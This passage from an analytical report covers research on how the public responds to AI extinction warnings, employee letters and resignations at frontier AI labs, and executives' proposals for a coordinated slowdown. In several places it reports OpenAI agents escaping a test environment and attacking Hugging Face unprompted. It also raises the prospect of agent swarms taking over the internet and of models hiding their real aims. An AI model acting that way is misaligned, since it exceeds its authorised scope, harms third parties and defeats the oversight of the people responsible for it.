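The change in the median makes the shift sound larger than it was. People chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, and Kestin and Soares coded each answer as the midpoint of its range. The median is the 45th of the 89 answers when ranked, so it can only jump from one range to the next, and a few people crossing a boundary can move it by 20 points. The mean rose by only 6 points, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Fifty-four of the 89 people gave the same answer both times, 29 moved up and 6 moved down.

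People who knew less about the subject moved more:

| Prior familiarity | People | Moved up | Unchanged | Moved down | Mean change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by own account | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 |

(One more person had heard nothing about the subject before.) Only two of the ten self-described experts changed their answer, and both moved down. That would happen a quarter of the time if each moved at random, so it is very weak evidence that the arguments fail with experts.

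The audience had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title, so they were not typical of the public. Their average estimate before anyone spoke was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among AI researchers who answered a similar question in the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues. The result therefore doesn't show how far the same talk would move people who would never have gone to it.

The study also had no control group, so the arguments may not explain the whole rise. Some people may have felt they ought to give a higher number after an hour with a persuasive speaker, even though their answers were anonymous. Others may have left early because they were unimpressed, and Kestin and Soares excluded the 40 people who completed only the first survey.

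Newcomers to the subject changed their views the most, which makes it more plausible that people were learning something, since newcomers had the most to learn. But newcomers may also be the most open to social pressure. Kestin and Soares also asked about familiarity only after the event, when people who had just heard several surprising arguments might well have concluded that they had known only "a little" beforehand. That alone would make the people who moved most look like newcomers. One of the two researchers was also the speaker, which is a good reason for someone else to repeat the study. They could invite twice as many people as the hall holds, admit half at random and survey both groups, ideally again a few months later.

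### Which messages make people want to act

People can raise their estimate of the risk and still do nothing about it, so Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, asked which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. The team came from the campaign agency Blue State, the think tank Centre for Future Generations and the Seismic Foundation, which works on public awareness of AI risk. They surveyed 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025 about 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk.

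They used a method called maximum difference scaling. Each respondent answered 15 questions, and each question showed four of the 18 messages at random. The respondent picked the most and the least compelling of the four. Across the whole survey, each message therefore appeared about 3,500 times. In the simplest way of scoring such a test, a message's score is

(times picked as most compelling − times picked as least compelling) ÷ times shown

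If a message appears 1,000 times and people pick it as most compelling 350 times and as least compelling 150 times, it scores +0.20. A message that people pick equally often as most and least compelling scores zero.

Messages about jobs had the highest average score. Messages about children also scored very well, and their scores varied least with wording. Weapons of mass destruction scored in the middle, and existential risk scored lowest. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme for most demographic groups, although 18- to 24-year-olds ranked it fourth of the six.

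This method forces people to choose, so they can't call every message important, as they tend to in ordinary polls. But it measures only relative strength. Every question produces one winner and one loser, so some theme has to finish last, even if all 18 messages would lead people to campaign, or none would. Because the test had no group that saw no message, it has no effect size in the usual sense and can't be used to estimate how many more people would sign a petition after reading about extinction. It also measured what people found compelling, not what they did. In focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected the threat to their own job with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. The winning theme may therefore be less good at mobilising people than its score suggests.

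Three messages are also a small sample of what could be said about extinction. One poorly received message, about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real, lowered the average for the mental health theme, which would otherwise have scored about zero. A bad message could have lowered the score for existential risk in the same way, although that theme's low rank across so many groups makes this less likely to be the whole explanation.

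Trippenbach and colleagues offer three explanations for the result: people avoid thinking about their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage less with dangers unconnected to their own experience. The researchers acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that any of these applies to AI. The middling score for weapons of mass destruction fits the third explanation better than the first, because those weapons also remind people of death, but their effects are already familiar.

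Campaigners did mobilise the public against nuclear war, a threat to civilisation, which is a difficulty for Trippenbach and colleagues' argument. They reply that when the television film *The Day After* came out in 1983, everyone had seen pictures of Hiroshima and millions of people remembered bombed cities. This suggests that a warning about AI might be more effective after something alarming has happened.

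Focus groups in the summer of 2026 seem to support this. *Engagious' Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of sessions in which people recorded their reactions while listening to a script. The July script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as reasons to worry about catastrophe, which liberals found fairly convincing and conservatives did not. The August script instead described how an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and hacked others in the Hugging Face incident, and it was much more persuasive.

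However, Engagious did not assign people to the scripts at random, and it changed other things between rounds, such as adding an acknowledgement that the risk sounds like science fiction. Participants in the July sessions supported all six proposed policies, including a requirement to report incidents, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Campaigners who mainly want those policies may therefore not need to persuade anyone that AI could cause extinction.

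Trippenbach and colleagues recommend a similar approach. They hope that anger about chatbots and suicide will lead to testing, audits and liability rules that also reduce catastrophic risks, but they concede that legislators might stop at age limits for chatbots. Google search data give this idea some support. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked when the Center for AI Safety published its statement in May 2023, while searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when news outlets covered a teenager's suicide.

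Politicians are an audience too. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay that advises against opening with extinction, acknowledges that a three-person team at the campaign group ControlAI won over more than a hundred UK parliamentarians with that opening. Nobody knows how many a different message would have won over, but a politician in a private meeting has more time to hear the argument, and more power to act on it, than someone reading a headline.

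### Do extinction warnings distract from present harms?

Some critics think warnings of extinction do harm even when they persuade people. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to these critics, quotes the 2023 *Nature* editorial's claim that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive", unlike discussion of "actual risks". The critics worry that time and money spent on a hypothetical catastrophe can't be spent on biased algorithms, deepfakes or lost jobs.

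The objection that warnings of existential risk distract from AI's present harms is right only if politicians or the public are focusing on future dangers, the warnings caused that focus, and it leaves less attention for present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) finds this case largely unsupported, partly because attention to immediate harms has not fallen and in some cases has grown alongside talk of extinction. That is some evidence against the objection, but attention to everything about AI grew after ChatGPT came out, and attention to bias or deepfakes might have grown even faster without the warnings.

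Hoes and Gilardi designed their experiments to get around that problem. They registered their hypotheses before collecting data, so they could not pick one to suit the results. They asked people to rate how capable AI is of causing immediate harms, how likely those harms were within ten years, and how significant they would be. If headlines about existential risk distract people from immediate harms, the group that saw them should give lower ratings than the control group.

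| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Change from control group | Adjusted P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
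| Impact | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A P value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually treat values below 0.05 as significant. But Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses across the three experiments, and if none of them were true, about three or four would still pass that test by chance. The adjusted values correct for this.

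Six of the seven changes are increases, the opposite of what the objection predicts, but only one increase is clearly larger than chance would produce. The best evidence for distraction is the fall in perceived impact in the second experiment, which only just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. The third experiment did not reproduce it. Based on the unadjusted P value, the third experiment's result is consistent with anything from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, so a fall of 0.42 looks too large. Unlike in the third experiment, half of the second experiment's participants were British and each person rated only one statement of each kind. Either difference could have affected the result.

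These experiments make it unlikely that extinction headlines substantially reduce ordinary people's concern about present harms. Hoes told the University of Zurich that talking about distant dangers does not automatically make people less alert to current ones, which is a slightly weaker claim than the paper's title.

However, the critics were mostly worried about institutions. A respondent can rate two dangers eight out of ten each, but a legislative committee that spends a morning on extinction can't spend that morning on deepfakes. Newspapers' front pages and research funders' budgets are limited too. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, likewise concludes that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Researchers could look at how committees and newsrooms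 divided their time before and after a major warning, but they would still have to estimate how these institutions would have used the time without the warning.

### Why some people reject the warnings

The most common reason people give for rejecting the warnings is that other problems matter more, and few dismiss the whole idea as science fiction. In 2023 Rethink Priorities asked 1,101 Americans whether they agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement, and why. *Rethink Priorities' Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* analyses the answers of the 342 who disagreed. Some gave more than one reason:

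- 36% said other priorities were more important, often climate change.
- 23% said AI would not cause extinction, though some of them worried about other harms.
- 22% said AI was not a threat yet.
- 9% said people would keep AI under control, for example because it only does what its programmers tell it to.
- 9% mentioned AI's benefits.
- 5% said AI was not capable of causing such harm, typically because it isn't sentient or has no emotions.
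- 3% called the idea science fiction.

The statement probably provoked some of the most common objections by ranking extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Many people objected to the comparison, and one wrote, "It's not nuclear war bad". Someone can reject that ranking and still want governments to regulate AI. The Center presumably chose the comparison to show how serious the danger was, but it also invited people to think of problems they considered worse. Among those who disagreed, 43% of younger people mentioned other priorities, compared with 28% of older people.

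Many people who said "not yet" seemed to think this settled the matter. One complained that Siri couldn't take down text messages reliably. But the warnings are about future systems, so the weakness of present ones is reassuring only if there will be enough time to prepare later. This objection is also the most likely to have weakened since 2023, because AI systems have become far more capable, but nobody seems to have repeated the exercise.

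Answering these objections might not change many minds. Rethink Priorities cautions that people may not know why they disagree and may come up with a reason when asked. Someone who says AI will always obey its programmers might learn that this is wrong and move on to another objection. An experiment could test this by correcting the misunderstanding for a random half of the people who hold it.

### Who gives the warning

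The evidence on messengers is thin. There appears to be no published experiment that gives people the same warning of extinction and randomly varies whether it comes from a scientist, a chief executive or an employee who has just resigned. Researchers would need such an experiment to measure the messenger's effect.

The closest study of whether the messenger matters is about AI's effect on the environment rather than existential risk. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) gave 2,142 Americans positive or negative messages about this effect and randomised whether the speaker was a scientist or a journalist. The speaker made very little difference, while positive messages reduced support for regulation. The speaker may matter more for warnings of extinction, because people can't check them against anything they have seen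 and might rely more on the speaker's expertise.

Scientists may have less authority on AI than on other subjects. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (Walter, Ophir et al., 2025) found, in surveys from 2023 to 2025, that US adults viewed AI scientists less favourably than climate scientists or scientists in general, mainly because they believed AI science has unintended consequences. This needn't make them doubt a scientist's warning about AI, since the warning fits what they already believe. Political ideology was also a weaker predictor of views of AI scientists than of climate scientists, so scientists may be able to reach both parties more easily on AI than on climate change.

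A joint statement might work differently from a single speaker because it signals that experts agree. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* reports two experiments in which messages about scientific consensus indirectly increased support for AI research by making people think that more scientists agreed. Those messages were about AI's benefits. Researchers disagree widely about how likely AI is to cause extinction, so a message about that risk could honestly claim agreement only that it deserves attention.

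The outlet that carries a warning may also affect how people respond. In *AI x-risk in the news*, the nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory surveyed people before and after they saw news items about the risk. An item from *The Economist* raised median concern by more than 2.5 points on a scale from 0 to 10, and the nonprofit suggests that trusted sources are more effective. But the items also differed in content, so the reputation of *The Economist* may explain little of the increase.

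For *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, the Institute for Family Studies showed US voters quotations about AI in January 2026 without naming the speakers. One of the two most popular described AI as working "against the working man, his liberty and his worth". Only 32% agreed with the investor Marc Andreessen's statement that developing AI is a moral obligation, and 31% disagreed. The results show which words people like, but to find out what the names add, the institute would have needed a second group that saw the same quotations with the names attached.

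The main evidence on executives as messengers comes from the Engagious focus groups, in which warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei failed to convince conservatives. They may distrust those particular men, suspect them of marketing, or want an example before they believe anyone.

There is less evidence about departing employees than about any other kind of messenger. They often give up money and status to speak, which should make them more believable than an executive who keeps building the technology. Jacob Coxon's resignation attracted attention, but the polls that followed can't separate the effect of his departure from the effects of what he said and other AI news that month.

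## How warnings led people to found AI companies, join them or quit

Some of the first people to take warnings about AI seriously responded by founding companies to build it. They expected someone to develop the technology even if they didn't, and thought it would be safer in their own hands. Many of their employees share the founders' fear of AI. Some stay to make the work safer, and others resign in protest. There is little evidence that either choice has slowed development.

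### Founding a company to make AI safer

In February 2015 Sam Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. That May, in an email made public years later through Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, he told Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop people from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. In December Altman, Musk and several others launched OpenAI as a nonprofit that promised to put a good outcome for everyone ahead of its own interests.

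The founders also worried about who would control AI. In 2017 two of them, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, wrote to Musk that they wanted to avoid an "AGI dictatorship". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system that can match people at most intellectual work. They shared Musk's fear that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind might create such a dictatorship, and they worried that Musk might too. People who fear what a particular rival would do with AI have a reason to build it faster, even if they think it is dangerous.

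Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to start their own company in 2021. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* describes them as an early wave of departing safety staff. In their launch announcement, they complained that large AI systems could be unpredictable, unreliable and opaque, a much milder worry than extinction. But their lead investor was Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter two years later.

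Anthropic's chief executive gives a fuller account of his reasons in a November 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He recalls entering the field in 2014 in the hope of speeding up medical research, and working on AI's risks by 2016. He came to think that the size of the risk depended on how people built AI, so a careful company could make the whole industry safer. Because he is defending his own strategy, his account of what he thought five years earlier may not be fully reliable, but he did co-write *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an early research agenda for the field, in 2016.

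About a quarter of Americans in Politico's September poll attributed AI leaders' warnings of extinction to marketing. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, replies that the leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies to promote, as Altman's blog post shows. He also cites a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics. Over half of them saw at least a 10% chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. The companies are therefore very unlikely to have invented the fear to sell products. Ambition may still have helped persuade the founders that the right response was to build AI themselves.

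### The race to the top

Amodei calls his theory of how one company can improve the others the "race to the top". It works in five steps:

1. A safety-minded company builds models good enough to attract talented staff and customers.
2. It adopts a responsible practice, and publishes its safety methods and its analysis of the risks.
3. Some recruits choose the company because of that practice. Customers and journalists may reward it too.
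4. Rivals see that they are losing recruits and copy the practice.
5. The risk falls across the industry, including from models that the first company had no part in building.

Amodei tries to speed up the fourth step. When candidates accept a job because of one of the employer's practices, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He writes that once a few candidates have done so, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

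He doesn't name a company or a practice in that passage, and being interested in a practice is not the same as adopting it. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) likes the idea but worries that candidates may praise a practice to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead its rivals about how much recruits care. Safety frameworks are a plausible example of the theory. Anthropic published one in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within nine months. However, the British government was also asking companies for safety policies in autumn 2023, so competition for staff can't be the only reason.

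The main objection is to the first step, because a company that builds some of the best models gives its rivals a reason to move faster. Amodei partly concedes this, writing that the race to the top works better for the leading company, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". He adds in a footnote that the strategy still works, less powerfully, for a company that isn't leading. Mowshowitz takes this as a reason not to lead. He also thinks that Anthropic's best practices are badly inadequate. If he is right, getting rivals to copy them does little to make up for a faster race.

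Zarkesh (2026), who led a research infrastructure team at Anthropic until about August 2026, describes in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* how the company's strategy changed. At first Anthropic was unsure whether to do capabilities research at all. It then aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and later came to see pushing toward recursive self-improvement as desirable. Zarkesh thinks the company put pressure on OpenAI and Google to do the same, and also helped Chinese developers, who could train their own models on the outputs of Anthropic's models (a technique called distillation).

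Zarkesh also argues that the strategy gives Anthropic's staff a motive to distrust everyone else. If its rivals were reasonably responsible, Anthropic would have less reason to race them, and staff who have built their identity around doing good would have to face the possibility that their work had done harm. They should be wary of how convenient their distrust is, even though it may be justified.

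Whether Anthropic has reduced the risk overall depends on how much safer it has made its rivals and how much sooner dangerous systems will arrive because of it, and nobody has measured either. The history is not encouraging, since OpenAI's founders distrusted Google, Anthropic's founders left OpenAI, and all three companies now compete to build the most advanced AI. But the money in AI would probably have attracted strong competitors to Google anyway.

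### What employees have asked for

Open letters by employees have mostly asked for the means to raise concerns or to slow down later, rather than for a slowdown now.

In May 2024 Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's team on controlling superhuman systems, resigned. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune (2024) lists eight more safety researchers who left, including co-founder John Schulman. That June, current and former employees of frontier companies published the "right to warn" letter, accusing the companies of stifling criticism, as The Verge's *Former OpenAI employees say whistleblower protection on AI safety is not enough* reports. The signatories wanted the companies to stop punishing critics, set up an anonymous way to report risks to boards and regulators, and accept public disclosure if that failed.

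The 2026 letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, had far more signatories. It came out on 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had hacked Hugging Face. Willison (2026) counted 1,324 signatures from employees of frontier companies within a few days. The signatories asked the US government to support international work on the technology and institutions that would make it possible to "deliberately pace" the most advanced automated AI development. Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they were asking for preparations, not for a change of pace yet.

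Amodei signed the letter, as did his co-founder Jack Clark and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, so it is weak evidence of a revolt against management. The signatories blamed competition, which discourages any one company or country from slowing down alone, and a chief executive can agree with that without changing anything at his own company. The signatures do show that both ordinary staff and some of the industry's most senior people were worried about the pace of AI.

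### The resignations of Coxon and Robinson

Jacob Coxon, 27, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic researching pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. In a statement reproduced in *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026), he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that AI's developers "earnestly believe" it could wipe out humanity by the end of the decade. He thought that many people at OpenAI had not grasped the stakes, and that people at Anthropic had but believed they must win the race because nobody else would act responsibly.

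Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested. That makes it hard to dismiss his warning as an attempt to raise Anthropic's value, although he still held shares in OpenAI. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead, but feared that the pressure to race would lead it to cut corners (*Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, 2026).

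Several of his former colleagues backed him publicly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that staff really do believe AI could kill all humans, and that "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade". Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) also quotes his admission that the company has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and is "not clearly on track" to find one. The estimate is Hubinger's own judgement, not a company forecast or a calculation. It is at least twice the 5% median in the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, whose question had no ten-year limit. Safety researchers would be expected to give higher numbers, since people who fear a danger are more likely to work on it, but they also know the systems better than most people do.

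Coxon's claims were not new. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compares the attention they received with that given to earlier departures. Leike's post in 2024 drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma's resignation from Anthropic in February 2026, with a warning that "the world is in peril", drew about a million in two days. Coxon's drew over 100 million within days, though he was much less senior than Leike. Lichtenberg suggests that anger about data centres had made the audience more receptive, and that people can start to find a claim more plausible just because they keep hearing it. The number of views doesn't show whether Coxon was right.

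David Robinson wrote the safety reports for 12 launches during his three and a half years at OpenAI, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an essay for The Atlantic on 3 October, he announced that he had quit and called the company's culture broken. OpenAI releases products, looks for problems and then improves its safeguards, a method it calls iterative deployment. Robinson wrote that this "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures grow as the systems become more capable, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). He wants AI laboratories to run like nuclear plants, where trial and error is not acceptable. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

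Anyone who accepts that AI failures are getting more serious has a reason to doubt a method that relies on failures happening first, so Robinson's argument doesn't depend on any probability of extinction.

### Whether to stay or leave

Five days after Robinson's essay, Yoshua Bengio asked other employees to follow. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), Bengio admits that he long played down the danger himself because he wanted to keep doing work he loved. He grants that employees have real reasons to stay, since insiders have far more information and resources than the public. But he argues that safety work inside the companies isn't slowing the race enough, and sometimes conflicts with their main aim of shipping the next model. He offers LawZero, the nonprofit he founded to build safe AI, as an alternative. It had just received commitments of more than $200 million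 from Canada and Germany, and Bengio is recruiting for it as well as giving moral advice.

No prominent employee appears to have answered Bengio's appeal directly, but others have chosen to stay at AI companies or join them. Hubinger stayed at Anthropic, which he believes is "trying its best". Joe Carlsmith, who had led a team at the funder Open Philanthropy that studied how dangerous AI might be, joined Anthropic in November 2025 to help design the character of its model, Claude. He announced the move in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025), almost a year before Bengio's appeal.

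In late August 2026, shortly before Coxon resigned, Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team to join METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) writes that his colleagues expect less conscientious people to take their places if they stop, but think they may take part in enormous harm if they continue. He left because he doubts that governments will restrain AI while nobody outside the companies can see what is happening at the frontier.

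Someone who puts the risk of extinction above 10% can reasonably keep working at an AI company. If the company will build the technology regardless, an employee should compare the risk if they stay with the risk if they leave, not with zero risk. The answer depends on the job. A company that loses a pretraining researcher like Coxon will probably hire another, and the world will be about as safe as before. A safety researcher's replacement might care less about safety, so leaving could do real damage, unless the research mainly helps the company release models sooner.

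That reasoning works for a single researcher, whom a company can replace. But Bengio is addressing many researchers, and a company can't replace most of its experts at once. Coxon told Time that his colleagues had an attitude of "almost resignation", in which each takes the race as given and tries to do their own part safely. If they all think this way, they won't find out what they could achieve together. Coxon did not tell everyone to quit, but asked researchers to consider using the moment "to call for different conditions", which they could do without leaving.

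### What staff pressure has changed

Employees have clearly forced a change at OpenAI at least twice, and neither change slowed the development of AI. In November 2023 the board dismissed Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he was back within a week. In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that departing employees had to promise never to criticise OpenAI or risk losing shares they had already earned. The company dropped the condition within days and released former staff from it. In the first case almost the whole workforce acted together, and in the second the demand was specific, easy to meet and embarrassing to refuse.

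The changes of 2026 are harder to attribute to staff. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had taken steps to pause training "partly in response to this", in a passage about the July letter and the incidents before it. But Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman said the Hugging Face breach forced OpenAI's pause. He said this within two days of the letter's publication, so the breach is the better explanation.

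The industry was also already changing direction when Coxon resigned. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes that Pachocki had said a day earlier that he expected developers to slow their work voluntarily. Amodei had signed the July letter and called for slower development soon after Coxon left. Anthropic then brought in embedded evaluators (outside assessors with roughly an employee's access), delayed its next pretraining run and moved many capabilities researchers to safety work. Zarkesh praises these steps without crediting staff pressure for them, and Amodei presents the company's actions as a continuation of its founding strategy. Coxon may have affected the timing, but only the company's internal records could show that.

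Amodei's theory gives some reason to think that departures matter. If companies change their practices because recruits turn them down, they should also worry about losing the researchers they have. But few people leave Anthropic, according to Zarkesh, so it has had little cause to worry so far. The company also dropped a pledge to halt development if it could not control the risks, despite its staff's concern for safety. The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) noted this change when Coxon resigned.

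Safety staff have often left OpenAI, and the company has repeatedly closed or reorganised their teams. It disbanded Sutskever and Leike's team in the month they resigned. Gizmodo reports that it disbanded an apparent successor, the Mission Alignment team, in February 2026. In August it closed the Preparedness team, which worked on catastrophic risks, according to OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026). The company may have closed some of these teams for reasons unrelated to the resignations, but the closures are still a poor result for anyone who hoped that leaving would push OpenAI to put more into safety.

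## What company leaders say in reply

The heads of frontier AI companies rarely deny in public that AI could be catastrophic. They disagree about whether anyone should slow down, and those who favour slowing down mostly want their rivals to do the same. A promise to slow down if rivals do is easy to make, so its value depends on whether the company would keep it.

In May 2023 Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed the statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and their companies went on training larger models. Earlier that month, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever had explained in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* why they were building the technology. They expected AI to lead to a much better world, and they thought trying to stop superintelligence would itself be risky and difficult. Those beliefs are consistent with both signing a warning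 about extinction and continuing to build.

Executives and investors have since given four main kinds of reply:

- **Agreement.** On 12 September 2026 Elon Musk, who runs the frontier company SpaceXAI, responded to Amodei's call for slower development with "Dario is right", as Berkowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*.
- **Agreement if others act too.** On 30 November 2026 Altman and Brockman proposed that all AI laboratories accept limits on superintelligence, so that cautious ones would not be left behind. Constantin (2026) covers the proposal in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.
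- **Denial.** David Sacks, a technology investor who advises President Trump, said of the fears in September 2026, "I think this is becoming a panic", according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*.
- **The claim that slowing is the greater danger.** In November 2026 Amodei rejected a complete pause, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

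One person can give more than one of these replies. Amodei, for example, wants slower progress but not a stop. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia accept that AI needs safeguards but think each company can provide its own, which doesn't quite match any of these replies.

### From testing models to slowing them

Between June and September 2026, Amodei went from asking governments to test models to asking the whole industry to slow down. In June, he argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the United States should regulate frontier models much as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. Outside testers would check any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model that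 posed unacceptable risks. Anthropic published a legislative proposal with the essay and promised substantial money to support it.

Amodei had previously asked only for transparency. He said that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the risks would take, so detailed rules might have missed the real ones. He changed his mind after Anthropic's own model Claude Mythos Preview showed how serious a threat frontier models posed to computer security. He thought governments might need tougher measures if AI came to resemble nuclear material, but added, "I don't think we should get ahead of ourselves".

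Hassabis went a step further in July by proposing a body that could slow the whole industry. Constantin (2026), in *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*, describes its model, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American brokers and is funded by them. Hassabis's body would vet frontier models before release. *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis Wants A New AI Watchdog* (2026) adds that AI companies would fund it, technical experts would staff it and the US government would oversee it. A body with power over every company deals with competition more directly than testing one model at a time. But companies that fund their regulator may also influence it, so the government's oversight would matter a great deal.

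Two weeks later, as Mowshowitz notes, OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed their employees' letter asking for the means to pace AI development.

OpenAI set out its position on 9 September, the day after Coxon resigned from Anthropic. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, called for mandatory national safety rules based on what models can do, and for international standards for "determining when and how development should slow or stop". He promised that OpenAI would slow or stop work on any system it could not sufficiently safeguard, though the company decides for itself what counts as sufficient until there are shared standards. He also wrote that nobody should pursue fully autonomous recursive self-improvement until it can be done safely.

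Amodei published the most detailed plan three days later. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he gave two reasons for wanting to slow down. AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. And in the Hugging Face incident, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. His plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take in order:

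1. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company gives outside assessors ongoing access like an employee's. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished models. ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) reports that they would have offices, access badges and company laptops. Anthropic committed to this step immediately.
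2. **Coordination among democracies.** Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei thinks that some useful agreements would be legally difficult without government support.
3. **Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, while taking seriously how hard it is to check that everyone complies.

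Amodei believes that even one or two extra years could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent them on alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. But he thinks the pause proposed in 2023 made little sense because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them. In his view, studying their alignment was like trying to learn about human psychology from bacteria.

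His June essay gives a reason to doubt that argument. In it, he complained that Congress can take several years to act and that policy was at least a year behind AI. More time in 2023 might have done little for alignment research, but it could have given legislators a head start.

Altman and Musk endorsed the September essay the day it came out, and Altman promised to let outside evaluators into OpenAI too. Musk's support may be partly self-interested, since Berkowitz notes that Anthropic is a major customer for his data centres. Altman later said that progress would still be rapid but "should be slower than it otherwise could be", because monitoring and other safety work have significant costs. In *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, Cheng (2026) called this a rare moment of agreement among the major laboratories, though other forces were still pushing them to accelerate.

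### The case against a coordinated slowdown

On 15 September, Zuckerberg rejected a coordinated slowdown, arguing that the market already rewards safety. He said people don't want AI agents that ignore their instructions, so companies have "a strong natural incentive to make their models more aligned" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*). He added that companies also face "significant liability" for harm (ABC News, 2026, *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach*).

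Zuckerberg thinks any company that needs more time can take it. Meta had delayed Muse, its AI agent, for several months to make it safer and more secure. "We didn't call for everyone else to do this before we would," he wrote. He also thinks companies should use most of their computing power to serve people rather than race toward recursive self-improvement. He repeated his case later in the month, according to The Express Tribune's *Zuckerberg pushes back against industrywide AI slowdown* (2026).

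The point about computing power deserves more attention than it got. If recursive self-improvement is the main danger, a company that uses most of its chips to answer customers' questions is making the world safer, and it can do so without an agreement with anyone.

Market pressure is less reassuring, because customers mostly punish failures that they notice and that hurt them. Hugging Face, the victim of OpenAI's agents, was not the customer who had set them to work. A model that hid its real aims would also keep its customers happy for as long as it hid them. Liability makes a company care about outsiders, but only up to a point, because no company could pay for a catastrophe that killed millions. Once a disaster is bad enough to bankrupt the company, its owners would lose no more if it were a thousand times worse. Mowshowitz likewise considers liability vital but not enough on its own.

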